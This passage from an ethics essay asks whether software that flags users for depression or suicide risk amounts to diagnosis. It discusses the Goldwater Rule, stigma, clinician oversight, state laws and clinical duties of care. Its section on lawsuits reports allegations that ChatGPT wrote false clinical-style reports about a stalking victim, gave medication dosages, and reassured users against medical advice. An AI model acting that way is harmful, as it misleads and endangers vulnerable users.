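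A device may detect some symptoms better than an interview does. The diagnostic manual counts slowed movement as a symptom only if other people can observe it, and a phone can measure movement all day. D'Alfonso and colleagues describe a study in which people with depressive tendencies took longer to release a key after pressing it, a delay that a psychologist would hardly notice in an hour-long appointment.

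At face value, Ruth's messages suggest three of the nine symptoms, two short of the minimum: she cannot sleep, food has no taste, and she sees no point in going to work. Each could have another explanation. For example, a viral infection can take away taste, and her job may really be pointless. The messages span three weeks, which meets the two-week requirement if the symptoms lasted through the days between messages. A psychologist would ask about the other six symptoms, how she was managing at work, what she drank, what medicines she took, whether she had ever gone days with little sleep and unusual energy, and what she herself thought was wrong. She might reply that she started steroid tablets for her asthma three weeks ago. That could change the assessment, because steroids can disturb sleep and mood, and she may never have mentioned the tablets to a friend.

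### Whether a flag can be a diagnosis

The companies are therefore right that their software does not diagnose in the full sense. But the lack of an examination leaves the conclusion weakly supported without making it more modest, because "possible depression" still names a disorder and applies it to one woman.

The word "possible" protects Ruth only as long as everyone who uses the label treats it as unconfirmed. Showing a helpline number to anyone who types a certain phrase implies very little about the person typing. But if a company sorts its users by the label, and an employee or another program then treats Ruth as depressed, the label is being used as a diagnosis without the grounds for one. The claim that platforms only flag users is plausible for the first kind of system but misleading for the second.

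Chatbots are harder to classify because they can ask questions. If a chatbot asked Ruth about all nine symptoms of major depression, her medicines and any past mania, and then told her she had the disorder, it would have done a good part of a clinical interview. It would be odd to call its conclusion a flag. The chatbot could not examine her or order a blood test, but many psychologists can't order one either and would send her to a doctor. The remaining difference is that a psychologist would be held accountable for a serious mistake.

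More accurate prediction would not by itself make an inference a diagnosis. D'Alfonso and colleagues imagine a model that always predicts the exact score someone would have got on a psychological test. If the test were the PHQ-9, the model would still only be screening. In 2024 they knew of no clinic that used fully automated diagnosis based on this kind of data.

### The rule against judging people from a distance

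Psychiatrists have argued since the 1960s about diagnosing people they have not examined, mostly because of politicians. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, about half of those who replied but less than a tenth of those asked. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine. The profession adopted the Goldwater Rule, as it is now called, in 1973, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017).

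*Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* reproduces the rule, which is section 7.3 of the association's annotated principles. A psychiatrist may share general expertise with the public, but may not offer a professional opinion about a particular person without "an examination" and "proper authorization". The rule covers people in the public eye and anyone "who has disclosed information about himself/herself through public media". That phrase was written with newspapers and television in mind. Read literally today, it would cover anyone who posts publicly about sleepless nights, though not Ruth, who mostly writes to friends.

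In 2017 the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee confirmed that the Goldwater Rule covers every professional opinion, including the opinion that someone has no mental disorder. A company that uses software to scan all of a platform's users also forms opinions of that kind if it assumes that anyone the software doesn't flag is well.

The committee gave three reasons for the rule. Psychiatric evaluation requires consent or some other authorization. Giving an opinion without an examination departs from established method, which includes a careful medical history, and so damages the integrity of the psychiatrist and the profession. Such opinions can also stigmatize people with mental illness.

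Critics reject some of this. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) describes the association's concern as protecting psychiatry's public image as a credible science, and objects that the rule conflicts with a psychiatrist's right to speak out, as a matter of conscience, about the stability of people in high office. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law complains that Maria Oquendo, the association's president in 2016, called breaches "potentially stigmatizing" without explaining how or to whom. That is a little unfair, since Oquendo published the committee's three reasons in March 2017, though her summary asserts the harm of stigma without arguing for it. In other settings, psychiatrists do give opinions about people they have not met, for example when a court asks an expert to review medical records. In 2017 the committee addressed forensic work and profiles for law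 enforcement, and kept the rule.

The critics' best argument is that the public may need to know about a dangerous leader. This doesn't apply to Ruth's platform, because she holds no office and nobody needs to be warned about her.

### Whether years of data can replace an examination

More data does not weaken the requirement of consent and, if anything, strengthens it, because ten years of private messages reveal more than a single speech does. The profession's reputation is not at stake when a social network makes a mistake. The remaining argument concerns method, and on that point there is a serious case for machine inference.

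An interview depends on memory and candour. D'Alfonso and colleagues point out that people answering questionnaires misremember and try to look good. Ruth may not know when her sleep got worse, but the platform's records could show which night it changed. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* (Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study of about 3.4 million Facebook messages and 142,000 images from 223 people, some with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders and some healthy volunteers. Using only material from before the patients' first psychiatric admission, the software could tell the groups apart more than a year in advance, with scores of 0.72 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People seldom see a psychiatrist a year before their first crisis, so clinicians had no chance to interview most of them that early.

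The result is impressive, but it concerns a small set of people whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. A longer record mostly adds more of the same kind of evidence, so if nobody asks Ruth about her thyroid, ten years of messages reveal no more about it than ten days of them.

More data also gives a classifier more ways to reach correct answers from irrelevant signals. Loch and colleagues describe software trained to find pneumonia in chest x-rays, which did very well until researchers tried it elsewhere. It had learned to recognise one x-ray machine, which stood in an intensive care unit and mostly imaged very sick patients. A classifier trained on years of social media data could rely on something equally irrelevant, such as a user's phone model or shift pattern, and its makers might not notice.

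The reason from method therefore still holds, but more narrowly. A long record can justify asking Ruth how she is, sometimes better than an interview would, but the company cannot learn from it what she would have said. Ruth is also worse off than Goldwater in one respect, because she cannot dispute a label she has never seen, whereas he could read the magazine and sue it.

### Revealing a condition and attributing one

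The platform can wrong Ruth in two ways that people often confuse. Suppose she is depressed and has told nobody, and her sister borrows her tablet and finds the screen full of advice about depression. The company has revealed a condition that Ruth had kept to herself. If the steroid pills explain everything instead, and her sister sees the same screen, the company has attributed to Ruth a condition that its evidence did not support.

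The Goldwater Rule guards against both wrongs. It requires consent mainly to prevent revealing, and an examination mainly to prevent attributing. The two wrongs need different remedies, because better software makes wrongful attribution less common and wrongful revealing more common. A company with a perfect classifier would never mislabel the Ruth who takes steroids, but it would always expose the Ruth who is depressed. A company that answers every ethical complaint with an accuracy figure has therefore addressed only wrongful attribution. A company can also commit both wrongs at once, by guessing correctly on poor evidence.

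Loch and colleagues explain why psychiatric illness used to be revealed only rarely. Clinicians can notice signs of it in how someone looks and talks, but to confirm it they need the person to sit for an interview and describe their thoughts. This requirement protected people's privacy, and software that infers illness from their posts may get around it.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes an extreme case, an April 2026 lawsuit in which a woman claims that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote false clinical-style reports about her that reached her family and clients. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew the user, who was stalking her, was dangerous. If her account is accurate, the reports did damage because they looked like a professional's work and so carried more weight with her clients than a crude insult from the same man would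 have.

### What a label does to someone

A wrong label can lead a person to the wrong treatment or hide the real cause of their symptoms. If Ruth accepted that she was depressed, she might not think to ask her doctor about the steroids. If she actually had bipolar disorder, an antidepressant taken alone could set off a manic episode.

A diagnostic label can also change how others see a person and how she sees herself. Loch and colleagues argue that the public often treats psychiatric symptoms as moral failings or signs of danger, and that stigma attaches especially to the diagnosis itself. Relatives and friends may share in the stigma, and the person may come to believe it, which psychiatrists call self-stigma. Their main example is a set of criteria for identifying people at high risk of psychosis. Clinicians apply these criteria in person, yet 76 percent of the people who fit them never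 develop a psychotic disorder. Loch and colleagues say that the number of cases prevented must be weighed against the number of people harmed by the label. If specialists are wrong this often, a platform that labels people without any in-person assessment has little reason to be confident in its labels.

A correct label can also do harm. In 2018 a GP watching television noticed a suspicious mark on the face of the football commentator Mark Lawrenson and emailed the BBC. It was skin cancer, and Lawrenson later thanked the GP on air. In 2020 a viewer wrote to the reporter Victoria Price about a lump on her neck that proved to be thyroid cancer. Nobody had asked for either opinion, but both may have saved lives. Suppose the GP had instead told the BBC that Lawrenson seemed to be developing schizophrenia. Even if that was correct, Lawrenson might have lost his job before he could see a doctor.

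Loch and colleagues, who use both cases, attribute the difference to stigma. They add that doctors are unsure what treatment to offer at the earliest stages of psychosis, whereas a surgeon can remove a tumour. Patients also have a right to know their diagnosis and a right not to be told it. A psychiatrist can find out which a patient prefers before telling her, but a notification from a platform gives her the news without that choice.

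None of this justifies silence. Stigma is also one reason people put off getting help, and treating depression as unmentionable sustains it. If Ruth is ill, a private message asking how she has been sleeping, with an easy way to reach a person, could help her a lot. It would reveal nothing to others and would not label her as depressed. A clinician would take a similar approach, asking before drawing a conclusion, admitting doubt, and staying to hear the answer.

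### Four kinds of clinical involvement

Companies often mention that clinicians helped build their systems, but how much this would have helped Ruth depends greatly on the clinician's role. A psychologist who advised on the design could have warned the engineers that night-time activity is a poor sign of insomnia. One who rated outputs could have read a sample of marked accounts and reported that many marks looked wrong. One who reviewed individual cases could have opened Ruth's account and removed the mark. Only a clinician who answered for the result would have provided clinical oversight. That clinician could have done all of this and also spoken to Ruth, and would have risked losing their licence if the conclusion was careless.

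OpenAI has the largest programme that a company has described in any detail. Its network includes nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on the October 2025 changes to ChatGPT, writing ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysing and rating its replies, and giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones, and found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o.

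They did not always agree with one another. On whether a given reply was desirable, the experts reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. If each expert approved half of the replies, they would agree on 50 percent by chance alone. If each approved 80 percent, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

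kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If OpenAI's figures are simple percentages, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 in the first case and between 0.09 and 0.28 in the second. OpenAI does not say how many replies the experts approved, so either case is possible. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

Clinicians also disagree about diagnoses. In the field trials for the fifth edition of the diagnostic manual, published in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients, and their agreement on major depression was low (kappa = 0.28). An examination therefore does not guarantee a correct label, and a defender of automated inference can fairly say that critics compare software with an idealised psychiatrist. A real psychiatrist's advantage is partly the ability to revise a diagnosis. If Ruth does not improve, or mentions the steroids in the second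 week, the psychiatrist can drop the diagnosis, whereas the mark on her account stays until someone at the company thinks to remove it.

OpenAI's experts judged replies, so their 71 to 77 percent agreement doesn't measure how often they would agree that a particular user was psychotic. OpenAI does not mention giving them the power to block a release or correct what the software concluded about anyone. Their advice and ratings were useful and probably improved ChatGPT's answers, but they do not amount to oversight of the inferences.

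Many health products are used without a clinician. No doctor supervises a home pregnancy test, because expert design and testing are enough. The woman who takes the test has also chosen to take it, sees the result first, and can read the error rate on the box. A company that offered Ruth the same terms would have much less need of a clinician.

Having a clinician review each case would not necessarily help either. Loch and colleagues warn that physicians tend to go along with unexplained software output to avoid liability. A reviewer with thirty seconds per account and no way to contact the user would probably do the same. In what D'Alfonso and colleagues call manual use, the clinician gets the phone data without a verdict and raises it with the client at the next session. They give the example of a client who stops charging their phone, which might suggest low mood until calendar and location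 data show a busy week with little chance to charge it. This works because the clinician knows the client and can ask. Doing it for a billion users would be very expensive, which largely explains why companies prefer advisers.

### Where the law draws the line

Illinois has gone further than most states in reserving therapy for human therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through artificial intelligence (AI), unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, issue treatment plans without their review, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation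 can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

An Illinois therapist may not use software to detect a client's mental state, even though the therapist would be there to correct its mistakes. But a social network that scans Ruth's messages without offering her therapy seems to fall outside the ban. The legislature wrote the law to address its worry about chatbots posing as therapists.

Other states also look mainly at what a product claims to be. Nevada's law of June 2025 bars companies from presenting an artificial intelligence system as able to provide professional mental health care. Two Californian laws took effect in January 2026. One applies the ban on false medical titles to companies whose software implies that it holds a health licence. The other requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.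 Companies need some way of recognising those users to follow the protocol, so California in effect requires a risk flag, although Illinois forbids therapists to use something close to one.

Medical device law depends even more on how a product is described. In the United States, software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention largely from the maker's own claims. Congress excluded software for general wellness in 2016. European law includes software intended for the "prediction" of disease, which seems closer to Ruth's mark, but it also relies mainly on the maker's stated purpose. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* quotes a journalist's observation that most companies must choose between seeking FDA approval and staying relevant, because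 consumer chatbots appear weekly without it. Relying on makers' descriptions rewards the wrong companies, because a firm that runs software silently may avoid the regulation it would invite by calling the same software a depression test.

Several plaintiffs are now asking courts to look beyond how companies describe their products. In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported on a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, who accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. Rosenthal says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosages and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

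Related cases mostly concern physical illness or drugs. In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice about mixing substances (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). They allege unlicensed practice and rely on California's rule about software that appears to hold a medical licence. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it planned how she should reduce her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

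The pastor's case comes closest to diagnosis. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT assessed his dizzy spells, told him that he was "nowhere near the count or depth" that leads to being permanently bedbound, and praised his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery". In July 2025 Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, which doctors said his immobility had probably made worse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. He is seeking damages for negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine", and a halt to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. If the complaint quotes the messages accurately, it is difficult to describe them as general information, because ChatGPT applied a clinical judgement to one man's symptoms and he acted on it.

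California's medical licensing statute might reach further than any of these suits. It defines diagnosis as any undertaking, by any method or device, to establish "whether a person is suffering from any physical or mental disorder", whether or not anyone pays. Read literally, this fits the software that marked Ruth's account better than it fits a chatbot discussing dosages. But a court might hesitate to read it so broadly, since the same words would cover a worried friend with a symptom checklist. And unlike Rosenthal and Winters, who can point to advice they received and injuries that followed, Ruth received no advice and would have to learn that the mark existed before she could bring a claim.

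## Whether making the inference creates a clinician's duties

A court may never decide whether marking Ruth's account counts as diagnosis under California's statute, but the moral question doesn't depend on a ruling. The platform did part of a psychologist's work, so perhaps it has a psychologist's duties, whatever it calls itself. Writers who think so base their arguments on what the platform does, how vulnerable its users are, or what it has found out. Articles often mix these arguments, although they fail at different points and lead to different duties.

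### The argument from function

Adam Hofmann, a physician, points out in *What Happens When an Algorithm Labels You As Mentally Ill?* that doctors may not try untested diagnostic methods on patients, let alone on crowds of people who know nothing about it, and may not share the data without consent. If data scientists use social media posts to diagnose mental illness, Hofmann asks, shouldn't they meet the same privacy and health standards? *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes Facebook as "acting like a health care provider" because it screens, analyses and acts on personal health information.

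The argument is that anyone who assesses people for illness takes on an assessor's duties, and that a platform takes on these duties because inferring depression or suicidal intent is assessing people for illness. The argument applies whether or not the assessor wants to make money. Hofmann's example is Samaritans Radar, a 2014 app run by a suicide prevention charity. It told Twitter users which of the people they followed might be suicidal, based on phrases such as "help me". The charity closed it after a public outcry.

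In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, the law professor Mason Marks explains that the usual American health privacy and research rules apply when a hospital predicts suicide from people's social media activity, but generally not when a social network does.

The first premise, however, is too broad. A friend who reads Ruth's messages and decides that she sounds depressed has assessed her, in a loose sense, and owes her kindness and some discretion, but not a validated test.

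Celedonia and colleagues consider a teacher who notices signs of mental illness or abuse in a pupil. The teacher has to report them but does not become a therapist by doing so. They think Facebook has gone further, because it collects users' data and acts on it. This distinction is not quite right, since teachers also collect a good deal of information about their pupils and act on it when they make a report. The more important difference is that the teacher was not searching for these signs. If a school ran every pupil's essays through software that looked for depression, parents would reasonably want to know whether the software worked, who saw the results, and what happened to the children it identified.

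Similarly, an off-duty psychologist at a dinner party can privately think the host seems depressed without breaching any code. But if the psychologist went home and started a file labelling everyone at the table, few people would still consider that part of the psychologist's private life.

Kelley and colleagues had depression scores for all 1,006 of their participants, but this did not make them the participants' psychologists. Their duties to the participants came from research ethics.

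Insurers are the most useful comparison. An actuary who uses your age and smoking to estimate how long you will live is not your doctor. But insurers also hire doctors to examine people, and courts and the medical profession have had to work out what such a doctor owes to someone who is not quite a patient. *Independent medical examinations* (Baum, 2005) found that courts in almost all American states had faced the question. They disagreed, but most found at least a limited doctor–patient relationship, which was enough for some malpractice claims. The American Medical Association (2021) also holds that the examining doctor has a duty of care, and has responsibilities to both the insurer and the person examined.

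The American Medical Association's *Work-related and independent medical examinations* (2022) lists several of these responsibilities. The doctor must explain that their role is to assess the person independently, and how this differs from a doctor's usual fiduciary role. The doctor must also keep health information confidential, tell the person about important incidental findings, and suggest further care where appropriate. Under the Association's *Industry-Employed Physicians & Independent Medical Examiners* (2022), even an insurer or employer who commissions the examination may receive information only on recognised grounds, such as the person's documented consent.

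The analogy is imperfect because these duties fall on a licensed doctor, not the insurer, but it shows that an assessor can have some of a clinician's duties without the others. The first premise is much more plausible if it concerns a practice instead of a single judgement. Someone who sets out to assess people for illness, does it regularly and acts on the results should make sure the assessments are sound. This applies to Ruth's platform but not to her friend at breakfast.

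### The argument from vulnerability

Patients tell psychologists things they would tell few other people. They cannot easily judge the psychologist's work, and they could suffer badly if the psychologist misused what they said. Celedonia and colleagues argue that Facebook's users are similarly exposed, without the institutional trust or the privacy standards that protect patients. They suggest that regulators could impose a doctor's duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on Facebook by treating it as an information fiduciary.

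The argument is that a party that knows more than the people who depend on it, and can harm them, must protect them. Users depend on platforms in this way, the argument goes, so platforms must protect users as clinicians protect patients.

The first premise covers many people who are not clinicians. Pupils depend on their teachers for years, and insurers understand their policies far better than most customers do. Teachers and insurers have duties as a result, but a school may tell parents that their child seems low, and an insurer may charge more to people it expects to claim. Ruth's closest friend could probably hurt her more with those messages than the company could, yet nobody expects an ethics committee to oversee their friendship. Dependence justifies some protection, but it doesn't follow that the protection should be the kind a clinician owes.

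Ruth was just as low, and just as reliant on the network for company, before the software marked her account. If vulnerability creates the duties, the platform owes them to every distressed user, including those it never assesses, and the inference plays no part in creating them.

I think the inference does add something, though it is narrower than the argument's defenders suppose.

The mark lets an employee, a hacker or an advertiser identify Ruth as depressed with a simple search, instead of having to read her messages. The company created that risk, and people who create a risk for others usually have to guard against it. This holds even if the mark is wrong. In an example from Marks, a life insurer buys predictions of suicide risk and refuses people cover or charges them more, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

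The argument is stronger for chatbots. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they want to die usually hopes for an answer, and may have told nobody else. OpenAI also looks for signs that users rely on the chatbot emotionally. A company that knows some users depend on its product can hardly claim that they never relied on it.

### The argument from knowledge

*AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) approaches the question through two invented cases. In the first, Alice is crossing a deserted bridge when she sees Bob on the wrong side of the railing, and she clearly ought to help him. In the second, Dave runs a company that maintains bridges, and a camera installed to detect damage shows Carol climbing over a railing. Dave has to call the emergency services, but he does not have to send out a rescue team or hire staff to watch for suicides.

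The cases rest on a test from Beauchamp and Childress. You have a duty to rescue a stranger if you know that the person risks a serious loss, your action is needed to prevent it, and it will probably work. Acting must also pose no significant risk, cost or burden to you, and the expected benefit to the stranger must outweigh any harm or burden to you that remains. The argument is that platforms sometimes learn that a user is in danger and can help with little burden to themselves, so they must act.

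This works well if Ruth writes that she has collected enough pills and will take them tonight, but badly if the company infers only "possible depression". In that case the company does not know whether she is in danger, her friends have read the same messages, and nobody has shown that a notice from the company would help her.

The test also omits the burden that a platform acting on flags places on people who were never in danger. It was made for a rescuer who can see one person on a bridge, so it weighs only the benefit to that person against the burden on the rescuer. With the middle threshold described earlier, about seven of every eight "rescues" would reach someone who was not suicidal. Those mistakes do little harm if the platform shows a helpline number, but can do a great deal if it sends a police officer to the person's door.

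American courts have considered how much a university must know about a student's risk of suicide before it has a duty to intervene. In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, the administrator of a dead student's estate sued the university, two professors and an assistant dean. The journal article *Negligence on the Part of a University or College* explains that the court limited this duty to cases where the university actually knows that the student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before, or has stated an intention to do so. The university should then start its suicide prevention protocol, or contact the emergency services if the danger is immediate.

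According to the law firm Goodwin (2018), suicidal thoughts without a stated plan do not trigger the duty, and staff who are not clinicians have no obligation to "probe or discern" hidden intentions. In a later case against Harvard over a student's suicide, a trial court found that the university owed him this duty because it knew he had attempted suicide in his first year. The court held that Harvard had met the duty by taking reasonable steps, including evaluating his condition (Holland & Knight, 2023).

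A court might not extend the rule to social networks, because their relationship with users is looser than a university's with its students. But the rule seems about right as a moral standard. It would cover the message about the pills but not the mark on Ruth's account.

The counterexamples to the other arguments do little to weaken this one, because a friend, a teacher, a researcher or a psychologist on holiday who learned about the pills would also have to do something. But a duty that falls on anyone who learns about them is not specific to clinicians, so the argument supports only a small part of the clinical code.

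If only knowledge creates the duty, a platform can avoid it by switching off the software, which gives companies a reason not to look. Halsband and Heinrichs accept most of this consequence, since they think private companies have no duty to search for suicidal users. They allow that Dave might have to tilt a camera if this did not interfere with his work, and that a platform would have a special obligation if it had helped to cause the danger. In 2022 they found too little evidence that social media had done so, but several families have since made this claim about chatbots, so the exception may matter more now.

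Finally, Halsband and Heinrichs ask what would change if Dave installed better cameras, had staff watch them day and night, and drove out to the bridges himself. He would be doing more than duty requires, but he would also be learning very private things about strangers, without the training or the confidentiality rules of a rescue service. A company that volunteers to search for suicidal people therefore needs to meet conditions that a chance witness does not. Halsband and Heinrichs propose independent evaluation of the software and strict confidentiality.

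### The case against clinical duties

In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, Toomey, a law professor who once worked for Cornell University's police, rejects the comparison with medicine altogether and regards finding people in immediate danger as emergency work. Many of these people never see a therapist, and some conceal their plans from their therapist. Friends, relatives and neighbours already call the police when they are worried, often mistakenly, and health privacy law does not apply to them. Toomey argues that Facebook is doing the same thing with more information, and that its software would be an improvement even if it were only slightly better than worried relatives.

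Facebook's staff also present the company as a helper, not a clinic. Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, begin with expert advice that people in distress should hear from those who care about them. Facebook already connects people with their friends, so it is uniquely placed to make this happen. The company first used software to prioritize the most urgent user reports, and later to find posts that nobody had reported. Pawson and colleagues describe the ethical questions as product decisions that required staff to balance competing values.

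The defence has some outside support. John Draper, who directed the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, called Facebook "way ahead of the pack", according to Advisory Board (2019), although the lifeline had received money from the company. Halsband and Heinrichs criticise Mark Zuckerberg's talk of friends and community because friendship involves shared activities and direct contact, which millions of users cannot all have with one another. Their objection is strong if Facebook claims a friend's role for itself, but weaker if it only puts Ruth in touch with her actual friends. A more serious problem for the defence is that the people who built the programme also judged whether they had struck the right balance. Facebook has an internal ethics board, but Marks notes that the company decides when to consult it.

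Toomey's argument depends on how well the software works, which Toomey admits to not knowing. It also covers only people in immediate danger. A neighbour who phones the police about a man on a roof is a poor model for a company that labels a user "possibly depressed" and keeps the label.

Defenders of the companies can also point out that Ruth never asked for an assessment and the company never offered her treatment. But an assessor can have duties without treating anyone, as the insurer's doctor does, and it would be strange if assessors owed people less because they hadn't asked them first. Still, if the company had no right to assess Ruth, perhaps it should stop assessing her rather than take on a psychologist's duties to her.

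A better objection is that clinical duties depend on one another, so imposing one without the others can do harm. Psychologists have to explain their results, which is safe enough when they have examined the person. If a platform with a classifier as weak as the one Kelley and colleagues tested had the same duty, it would have to tell 385 of the 1,000 users in the earlier example that they might be depressed, and 333 of those 385 would not be.

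Requiring an examination first would solve that problem but take an enormous amount of clinicians' time. A company that scanned a billion users every week at the middle threshold would have more than 11 million flags to follow up. If each follow-up took twenty minutes and each clinician had thirty hours of appointments a week, the work would occupy about 126,000 clinicians.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why adopting medicine's principles is not enough for companies to get medicine's results. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, whereas developers work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders. Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. It also has ethics committees, licensing boards and other institutions that turn principles into daily practice. A bad doctor can lose the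 right to work, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

The evidence on ethics codes supports Mittelstadt. One study found that a leading computing association's code had little effect on engineers' day-to-day decisions. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that adopting a code does not measurably reduce misconduct unless the organisation builds the code into its culture and enforces it. If Ruth's platform announced that it would follow the psychologists' code, not much would change for her.

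Companies should be careful about citing Mittelstadt in their defence, however, because the argument shows that clinical duties would need enforcement, not that companies should be exempt from them. Mittelstadt wants governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and wants ethics to address businesses as well as their employees.

The last objection is that companies may stop looking for suicidal users if looking brings heavy duties that they could avoid by ignoring those users. Facebook left the European Union, where data protection law is stricter, out of its programme, and Halsband and Heinrichs criticise the result as all or nothing.

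Hospitals develop suicide prediction under the strict rules that companies avoid, and those rules evidently did not prevent the work. Marks describes one study that used the records of nearly 3 million patients and another of 5,167 adults. The model in the second study scored 0.82 a week before a first suicide attempt, where guessing would score 0.5. But when Marks wrote in 2019, hospitals were still using such models mainly for research, while Facebook had already prompted at least 3,500 welfare checks. The hospitals' slower adoption may have been proper caution or lost time, and it is hard to say which without knowing how the checks turned out.

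### Research review, public health and a duty of care

Research ethics, as well as clinical ethics, could supply rules for such programmes. In a 2019 opinion paper, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, Barnett and Torous wanted Facebook's suicide prevention to meet the standards of clinical research. CBS News reported that this would mean review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data the company used. Celedonia and colleagues take a similar view because they think the programme amounts to "a large-scale medical research project". They propose that a panel of impartial experts help with an ethical review before a company collects sensitive data, and think this process could eventually become binding law.

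Facebook does not claim that the programme is research, according to The London Economic. The programme differs from research in one way, since researchers find out what happened to their participants. A Facebook spokeswoman told Marks that the company usually does not learn the outcome of a welfare check, because emergency services keep it confidential.

Research review would be stricter than the clinical code in one respect, because a review board can stop a study before it begins, while a psychologist can see a new client without a committee's permission. Prior review suits a new system better than one that has run for years, so Marks adds that independent committees should monitor continuing programmes for safety and effectiveness. In a later article, *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Marks concluded that the risks were high and the benefits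 unclear, and that Facebook should monitor users less for suicide risk.

Public health ethics starts from the population. A city that treats its drinking water does not ask each resident for consent, but it should be able to show that the treatment works, that the burdens are fair, and that no less intrusive measure would work. This approach seems to suit software that scans everyone, but a health department answers to the public. Critics complained that Facebook had assumed "the authority of a public health agency" while keeping its methods secret, according to *Facebook is taking on the role of a public health agency* in Becker's Hospital Review. Halsband and Heinrichs would have public bodies set the conditions under which companies may take part.

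A public health approach would also compare scanning with other ways of preventing suicide. Celedonia and colleagues point to Denmark, where clinics offer suicidal people counselling, therapy and practical support. Researchers have linked these clinics to long-term reductions of 29 percent in fatal suicidal acts and 18 percent in non-fatal ones. Flagging people as at risk does little good where there is no such clinic to refer them to.

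The newest proposals would create a general legal duty of care. In *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls on Congress to impose one on chatbot companies. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing, developing and running their products. They would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires any of this now.

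A duty based on foreseeable harm has an advantage over one based on knowledge, because a company cannot escape it by choosing not to know. Testing before release also matters, since a lawsuit may come too late. Character.AI, which faced claims that its chatbots contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

The proposal would not help Ruth, who is an adult and uses a social network. It might also push companies to flag too many people, because a missed suicide can lead to a lawsuit and a false alarm rarely does. And a company could take every reasonable precaution against harm and still use what it inferred to sell things.

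### Which duty each argument supports

Matching the arguments to individual duties in the clinical codes is more useful than asking whether a platform is like a clinic.

| Clinical duty | Argument that supports it | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A sound basis for conclusions | Function | The company tests its software on people whose condition it knows, and publishes the error rates |
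| Explaining the assessment | Function | She can learn that the company assesses users, and how far to trust the result |
| Confidentiality | Vulnerability | The mark does not reach advertisers, insurers or curious employees |
| No exploitation | Vulnerability | Nobody uses her low mood to sell her anything |
| Acting on serious danger | Knowledge | If she writes that she plans to die, the company offers help |
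| Informed consent | None of the three on its own | The company may have to tell her about the assessment, but not necessarily ask first |
| Loyalty to her interest above all | None of the three | The company may still put its own business first in other ways |

Some of these duties are much cheaper than others. Testing the software costs about the same whether it scans a thousand users or a billion, and keeping a mark away from advertisers needs no clinicians. The objection that heavy duties would drive companies away therefore applies mainly to examinations and follow-up care.

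These arguments only partly support requiring consent. The insurer's doctor has to explain the examination, which suggests that the company should at least tell Ruth about its software. The argument from knowledge weighs against requiring consent, since nobody asks permission before shouting to a man on a bridge. Research ethics gives a stronger reason to ask for consent, but only while the programme counts as an experiment.

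None of these arguments supports a duty of full loyalty. If the argument from vulnerability is right, the company may not use Ruth's low mood against her, but it need not put her health first. At three in the morning, a psychologist who cared about her sleep would tell her to put the phone down, whereas the company could show her another video without breaching any duty that these arguments support.

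## Informed consent to being assessed

None of these arguments shows that the company must ask Ruth before it assesses her, but respect for her autonomy might. Companies seldom deny that consent matters. They are more likely to say that Ruth consented when she accepted the terms of service to open her account.

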